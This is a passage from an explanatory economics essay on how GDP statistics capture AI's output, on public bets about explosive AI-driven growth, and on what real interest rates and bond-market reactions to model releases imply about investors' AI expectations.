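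Some AI output counts directly in GDP. Households buy subscriptions, foreign customers buy exports, and the national accounts treat research and development as investment. Korinek and McKelvey put the computing used for training and research at $110 billion in 2025, and estimate that its quality-adjusted quantity grew by 788 percent. Official figures don't make this adjustment for better training methods. If only this computing counted as final output, the direct two-year Fisher comparison would give a contribution of 0.8 points instead of 5. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) applies the standard national-accounting rules to AI and finds more basic difficulties, including what to count as AI production and where to get the data.

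Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to become more visible in GDP if it can replace workers. Better chips and free online services mainly helped people do things, so their economic effect depended on how much people could do with them. AI that replaced workers would compete with human workers instead of with last year's AI, and its price might fall more slowly. Growth in AI output would then raise GDP more directly, perhaps suddenly. The growth that GDP misses today is therefore a weak reason to expect it to miss a later boom. The double-digit growth projections mostly assume that AI replaces workers on a large scale, which is when Korinek and McKelvey expect GDP to capture more of its output.

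### New goods and free services

A price index can compare only products that exist in both periods. If a new medicine costs $1,000 and a patient would have paid $5,000, GDP counts the $1,000 spent but not the $4,000 difference, which is called consumer surplus. Old products also provide consumer surplus, but a new one brings all of it at once, and statisticians have no earlier price to compare. Korinek and McKelvey cite the economist Jerry Hausman's finding that official US figures overstated telephone price inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because statisticians were slow to include mobile phones.

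Free services are an extreme case. Coyle and Poquiz reported in 2025 that ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service, out of an estimated 400 million weekly users. For each paying user, about 25 others made no purchase that the national accounts could record as household consumption. Economists have tried to fill this gap with a measure called GDP-B (the B stands for "benefits"), by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service. Trammell thinks perfect surveys of this kind would solve the usual problem with new goods, but not the problem of tastes changing with income.

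The unmeasured benefit of AI would have to be very large to change growth much. One percent of American GDP is about $900 per person. If everyone gained free AI services worth $900 a year, a broader measure that counted them would show one extra percentage point of growth in that year, and none in the next unless the services became more valuable. To add a point every year, the unmeasured benefit would have to increase by about $900 per person each year, and by more as the economy grew.

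Trammell and Jones try to avoid the problem by measuring well-being without a price index. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much extra pay people require to accept a slightly greater risk of dying. If life gets better, people should be willing to give up more to keep it. In their model,

growth of lifetime well-being = growth of the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate

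The interest rate corrects for an extra dollar meaning less to people as they get richer. From 1940 to 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States grew by 6.0 percent a year in current dollars. With impatience of 1 percent and an interest rate of 4.7 percent, well-being grew by 2.3 percent a year, about sevenfold in total. Under the usual approach, which assumes additional consumption brings less and less benefit, well-being only doubled.

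The results are preliminary, and raising the assumed interest rate by one percentage point lowers estimated growth by one percentage point. They also imply that well-being has fallen by 0.5 percent a year since 1980, which is hard to believe given the internet and much better medicine. So the method isn't yet reliable enough to replace GDP in judging an AI boom.

### Past growth has the same flaws

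In the 1990s, the economist William Nordhaus used the history of lighting to test how well price indexes capture new technology. He measured the price of light per lumen-hour instead of the prices of candles, oil and lamps. As part of the research, he burned sesame oil in an ancient type of lamp and measured its brightness. Buying 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what a 75-watt bulb gives in an hour, took more than five hours' work in 1800 and less than half a second's work by 1992.

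Conventional indexes missed most of this gain because they treated each new kind of lighting as a separate product. Nordhaus estimated that they had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of about a thousand, or 3.6 percent a year. He then asked how much real wages would have risen if other goods had similar but smaller errors. Conventional estimates showed a 13-fold rise between 1800 and 1992, while his corrected figures ranged from 40-fold to 190-fold, so official growth of 1.3 percent a year could have been 1.9 to 2.8 percent. Lighting is an extreme case, and the estimates for the other goods were partly guesswork, but the example shows that statisticians were missing benefits of new technology long before AI.

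Anyone who adjusts AI-era growth for new and better products therefore has to adjust the growth they compare it with too. Suppose official statistics show growth of 10 percent a year, compared with 2 percent in the past, and both figures are 1.4 points too low, near the upper end of Nordhaus's range.

| Comparison | Past growth | AI-era growth | Multiple of the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 2.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 |
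| Both corrected | 3.4% | 11.4% | 3.4 |
| Only the AI era corrected | 2.0% | 11.4% | 5.7 |

Adding the 1.4-point correction to both periods makes the boom look less extreme as a multiple of past growth, because 1.4 points is much larger relative to the past rate. The gap between the two rates remains 8 points. Correcting only the AI era makes the boom look more extreme than it does in the official figures.

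The errors could be larger for AI than for earlier technology. In this example, though, official figures would have to miss 7 points of growth a year in the AI era for the corrected multiple to be as high as 5. Economists looked for a rise in such errors when productivity growth slowed after the mid-2000s, because some people thought the statistics were missing the value of the internet. Korinek and McKelvey cite research by David Byrne, Chad Syverson and others, which found that the errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown, and that they didn't closely match where it was worst.

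## What growth have people bet on, and what do bond prices imply?

In August 2026, Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill bet $60,000 that US output per person would grow by 15 percent in a year by the end of 2033. Moll, who considers 4 to 5 percent a better baseline, and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against them. Bettors have to agree in advance on what counts as extreme growth, so their terms are more precise than those of most forecasts.

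### The 15 percent bet

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms. Let y be real GDP per person in a given quarter. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the last one of 2033,

y ≥ 1.15 × the highest y in any quarter up to a year earlier

| Clause | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| The measure is BEA's series for real GDP per person | Counting inflation or population growth as AI-driven growth |
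| The comparison is with the highest value up to a year earlier | Counting a rebound from a recession |
| The population includes only humans | A fall in output per person because statisticians start counting AI systems as people |
| The first BEA release with a qualifying quarter settles the bet | Reopening the bet whenever BEA revises old figures |
| Results between 14.5 and 15.5 percent wait for BEA's third estimate | Settling a close result on early data |
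| Stakes rise with consumer prices from August 2026 | Paying the winner in dollars that buy less |

Without the peak clause, a rebound from a slump could decide the bet. In the spring of 2021, for example, US output was about 12 percent higher than a year earlier. The clause's one-year gap also matters because, in an economy that grows every quarter, the latest peak is always the previous quarter. Without the gap, MacAskill's side would need 15 percent growth in three months.

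The payout is adjusted for consumer prices, while the growth rate depends on BEA's own price index. With consumer prices rising 2.5 percent a year, MacAskill would be owed about $48,000 rather than $40,000 if he won at the very end of 2033.

In the official American record, only the Second World War boom would have met the 15 percent condition. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues would just meet it, with growth of about 16 percent per person in 2029 if the population grows by half a percent. But Moll could win even if AI transformed the economy. If output per person grew by 10 percent a year from 2028 to 2033, Americans would become 77 percent richer in six years without reaching the threshold. A win for Moll would therefore be weak evidence for the lowest projections. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides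 with Moll.

### Bets on the world economy

Matthew Barnett, who thinks AI could greatly speed up growth, made two earlier bets on gross world product. *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post in the economist Bryan Caplan's newsletter Bet On It, gives the terms of both. Barnett wins the first, against Ted Sanders, if world output or world energy use rises more than 30 percent above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. The output condition matches Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

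The energy half of the bet avoids the problems of price indexes because energy use is a physical quantity, but it could miss a boom that came mostly from software or better medicine. Caplan's bet with Barnett leaves energy out. Caplan doubts that world output could "more than double" in a year because building permits take so long, but the threshold of 130 percent of the previous peak requires growth of only 30 percent.

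Both bets are at 4 to 1, with stakes in units of an American stock index instead of dollars. If Barnett wins his bet with Caplan, he receives whatever $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 in July 2023 is then worth. Caplan's reason for using an index is that $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right.

Caplan's later bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is about the level of output. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether for better or worse. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Caplan will judge the bet and has promised to count production that official statistics leave out, such as factories that AI systems build in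 space for their own purposes.

Quadrupling output in 20 years requires average growth of 7.2 percent a year. If growth stayed at its recent 3.4 percent until 2034, it would have to average about 11 percent over the following decade. Karnofsky could therefore win without a single year of 30 percent growth, while one such year could be enough for Barnett to win. If growth were 3.4 percent in every other year, world output in 2044 would then be only about 2.5 times its 2024 level.

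Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on the dangers of AI, discussed a related bet. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's views implied a higher chance than his own that the world economy would double within four years before AI ended the world. Doubling in four years requires growth of 18.9 percent a year. Christiano suggested a milder condition of four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent before 2045, and put the probability at around 25 percent. Four years of 10 percent growth would raise output by 46 percent.

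| Bet | Condition | Deadline | Odds | Stakes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's side against Moll's | US output per person 15% above its peak as of a year earlier | End of 2033 | 4 to 1 | August 2026 dollars |
| Barnett against Sanders | World output or energy use more than 30% above its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | 4 to 1 | Stock-index fund |
| Barnett against Caplan | World output more than 30% above its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | 4 to 1 | Stock index |
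| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output at least 4 times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | 5 to 1 | Inflation-adjusted dollars |

### Why the odds are not probabilities

Someone who stakes $1 to win $4 breaks even if the chance of winning, p, satisfies

4 × p = 1 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 20 percent. The August terms list this as the implied probability of fast growth, but it isn't a joint forecast. It is the point at which the bet would be fair, so MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower.

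Even that interpretation assumes that a dollar is equally valuable whether growth is fast or slow, and that the loser will pay. Let k be the number of dollars a bettor can win for each dollar staked, m the value of a dollar after a win compared with its value after a loss, and q the chance that a winner collects. The break-even probability becomes

p = 1 / (1 + k × m × q)

For Karnofsky's bet, k is 5, so the simple break-even probability is 17 percent. World output would roughly double by 2044 at its recent growth rate. If it quadrupled instead, and Karnofsky's income rose in proportion, he would be twice as rich as he would have been otherwise. If a dollar were then worth half as much to him, the break-even probability would be 29 percent. If he also had only an 80 percent chance of collecting, it would be 33 percent. Karnofsky would also win if world output halved, and this possibility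 lowers the break-even probability because money would then be worth more to him.

The adjustment is smaller for the August bet, which settles as soon as a qualifying quarter appears in the data. If MacAskill's side were only 15 percent richer by then, and each dollar were worth proportionally less to them, the break-even probability would rise from 20 to 22 percent. It would rise further if they expected to be ten times richer soon afterwards. By the same reasoning, Moll and Ho would find it easier to pay in a booming economy.

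Some people would probably value the winnings more after a boom. An office worker who expected to lose a job to AI could bet on fast growth as insurance. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to that worker after a boom as without one, a bet at 4 to 1 would be fair even if the probability of a boom were only 11 percent. MacAskill's case is different because Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. It is hard to say whether $40,000 would do more good there before or after growth had taken off.

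Winners may also have trouble collecting. The August bet relies on the parties' honour, with no money set aside. Barnett and Caplan will call off their bet if either dies. No bettor could collect after human extinction, which is why Christiano had trouble designing a bet for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky could win before 2045 only once the end of the world looked so near that four years of fast growth no longer seemed possible.

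### From growth to interest rates

Bond investors have far more money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to cause explosive growth, real interest rates would already be very high. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up.

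The rule comes from a choice between spending a dollar now and lending it for a year. Let C₀ be a person's consumption this year, C₁ consumption next year, and u′(C) the benefit of one more dollar of consumption. Lending the dollar returns 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. People also discount next year's benefits at a rate ρ. They are indifferent between spending and lending when

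u′(C₀) = u′(C₁) × (1 + r) / (1 + ρ)

Economists often assume that u′(C) = C^(−1/σ), so an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. If consumption grows at the rate g, then C₁ = (1 + g) × C₀, and the condition becomes

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^(1/σ)

Taking logarithms, and treating each rate as continuously compounded, gives

r = ρ + g/σ

Here g is growth in consumption per person, and the rate ρ reflects impatience and the chance of dying before spending the money. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ, measures how willing people are to let their consumption change over time. If σ is low, people want steady consumption, so someone who expects to be rich will borrow heavily unless interest rates are very high. *AGI and the EMH*, an earlier post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish that makes the same argument, uses σ for the inverse of this quantity, so its rule is r = ρ + σg.

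With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 2 percent implies a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. Economists usually set σ between 0.2 and 2, and the implied interest rate depends heavily on which value they choose.

| Expected growth | Real rate if σ = 0.5 | Real rate if σ = 1 | Real rate if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% | 6% | 3.5% |
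| 10% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| 15% | 31% | 16% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 61% | 31% | 16% |

Actual interest rates are far from the rates at the bottom of this table. The US government sells inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, whose yields are real interest rates. The 30-year yield was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 and about 2.5 percent for much of 2025. In the countries and years that Chow and colleagues studied, long-term real rates never exceeded 5 percent.

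If investors thought AI might kill everyone, that would also raise interest rates through ρ, the rate at which people discount the future, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors expect neither explosive growth nor extinction, but we couldn't tell from high rates alone which of the two they expected.

### How large a chance could low yields hide?

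Investors don't have to be certain about AI for it to affect yields. Suppose there is a chance P that explosive growth or extinction comes well before a 30-year bond matures. In either case, the repayment would be worth almost nothing to the lender. The bond's price would then fall to about 1 − P of what it would otherwise be, and its yearly yield would rise by roughly

−ln(1 − P) / 30

A 20 percent chance would add 0.7 percentage points to the yield, a 50 percent chance 2.3 points and a 90 percent chance 7.7 points.

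The fuller model in *AGI and the EMH* spreads the probability of AI's arrival over many years. In the model, if AI arrives, there is a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone and an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent.

| Chance that such AI arrives | Effect on the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | +0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | +1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | +3 points |
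| 50% by 2032 | +6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | +13 points |

The model puts the 30-year yield at 2.8 percent even with no chance of such AI, well above the 1.6 percent that investors were earning when the post appeared, so changes in the model's yields are more informative than their levels. The yield hardly depends on whether AI brings growth or extinction. With the same arrival dates as in the 45 percent case, raising the chance that AI kills everyone from zero to 100 percent moves the yield from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

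These results are good evidence that the typical bond investor doesn't consider explosive growth likely within ten years, but poor evidence against a 10 or 20 percent chance of it by the 2040s. Thirty-year real yields rose by 2 percentage points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks raising interest rates. An effect of half a percentage point would be very hard to see among changes like these.

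### Do real rates follow growth?

Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10 to 20 years, and found that higher yields came before faster growth. The evidence is limited because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together. Ageing populations may also have lowered both growth and interest rates.

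Chow and colleagues ran a broader test using professional forecasts from 89 countries. They found that when forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with individual estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point. If the relationship stayed the same at much higher growth rates, a jump from 2 to 30 percent growth would raise real rates by about 15 points, instead of the 28 points that the rule gives with σ at 1. That would still be far above anything in the data.

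In the tests of how expected growth and interest rates changed over time, expected growth explained at most 10 percent of the variation in rates. Chow and colleagues accept that many other things affect rates, but argue that a rise in growth to 30 percent would outweigh them. Their argument is strong if investors are confident that such growth is coming, but much weaker if investors think it has only a small chance.

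Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2015), in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, examined data going back to the nineteenth century and concluded that the link between interest rates and trend growth was "much more tenuous than widely believed". Chow and colleagues think studies of this kind suffer from poor data. Most old bonds were not linked to inflation, so researchers had to guess how much inflation investors expected, usually from past inflation. Inflation-linked bonds avoid much of this guesswork, but they have existed for only a few decades and in few countries. Short-term rates can also mislead, because a central bank that raises them too far slows growth.

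### Yields after new AI models

If AI progress made investors expect faster growth, then under the rule, yields should rise when companies release better models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found the opposite. The July 2026 version examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on TIPS fell too, so lower expected inflation can't explain the whole result. The paper's earlier version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), found similar declines around releases in 2023 and 2024.

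They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. A release counted as good news if the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier, and as bad news if it moved later. Yields fell mainly around the good news. To check that the pattern wasn't a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with those for randomly chosen dates, dropped up to three releases at a time, and allowed for economic news and central-bank meetings. The declines around good news remained large, although some were no longer statistically significant.

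Under a standard model with σ at 0.5, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. Either would be a strange reaction to evidence that AI is improving faster.

The effects probably don't last. Thirty permanent declines of 0.1 points would have lowered yields by 3 points in three years, yet long-term yields were no lower at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2022. Other forces could have pushed yields up by just as much, but a simpler explanation is that most of the declines faded. The direction of the effect may also depend on the type of model. According to Andrews and Farboodi, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone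 can download.

One explanation is that faster growth makes government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and a coauthor, points out that tax revenue rises with the economy, while much government spending doesn't. It estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent, to the value of US government debt, unless Congress used the extra revenue for tax cuts. This could explain small declines in yields, but it probably isn't hiding an expectation of explosive growth. Safer debt can lower yields only by removing the extra return that investors now demand for risk, which is far less than 28 percentage points.

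PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* shows that at least one large bond investor takes this explanation seriously. PIMCO thinks AI could lower real interest rates over the medium term, through safer government finances and more cautious saving, even if it eventually raises growth.

### Objections to the rule

The rule assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. When they don't, they save more in case growth disappoints, which lowers interest rates. If growth varies randomly around its average in the usual bell-shaped way, with a variance V, the rule becomes

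r = ρ + g/σ − V/(2σ²)

If σ is 1, expected growth is 10 percent and the standard deviation is 30 percentage points, the last term is 0.3²/2, or 4.5 points, which lowers the real rate from 11 percent to 6.5 percent. Chow and colleagues tested a version of this objection by adding a 20 percent chance that the economy stops growing by 2053. With that risk included, the 45 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 still raised 30-year yields by 2.1 points, compared with 3 points without it.

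Unequal gains are a more serious problem. If AI makes a few investors very rich while most workers fear for their jobs, those workers will want to save more. Chow and colleagues reply in *AGI and the EMH* that wealthy investors have the most influence on prices, and that 30 percent growth would be impossible without benefits throughout the economy. But in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, workers as a group gain almost nothing from AI even as growth reaches 15.4 percent.

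Their 2023 paper also covers people who can't insure themselves against losing income. The rule then becomes r = ρ + g/σ − γ, where γ reflects the risks facing whoever most wants to save. If AI doesn't change γ, faster growth raises interest rates as much as it does in the rule without γ. But AI that threatened people's jobs would probably raise γ along with growth.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In Maresca's model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free real rate falls to near zero. The result depends on who gains and how they save. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that interest rates would rise substantially if a household's share of the future AI workforce depended on its wealth when the technology arrived.

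Nicholas Decker raises a different objection in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). If AI creates much better products, a future dollar could buy things that no amount of money buys today. People might then save more, even if they expected to be rich. The 2023 paper concedes that new products could keep the value of money high. If they did, explosive growth might not raise interest rates at all, though extinction risk still would.

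Finally, the investors who expect explosive growth may be too few to affect prices. Chow and colleagues reply that investors could profit enormously from such a large mispricing. If long-term real rates rose by 3 points, a fund holding long-term inflation-protected bonds could lose about 60 percent of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would gain. They estimate that $1 trillion is at stake in US government bonds alone. To show how much investors can work out, they cite the economist Armen Alchian, who in the 1950s identified lithium as an ingredient of the hydrogen bomb by noticing that shares in lithium producers had soared.

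Those investors could expect to profit within months, though. Someone who bets against 30-year bonds may have to wait many years for others to agree, and could run out of money first if yields fall. Christiano has said publicly that he made this trade. Its advantage over the August wager is that he could collect as soon as other investors changed their minds, before the economy had grown any faster and while the money was still worth having.
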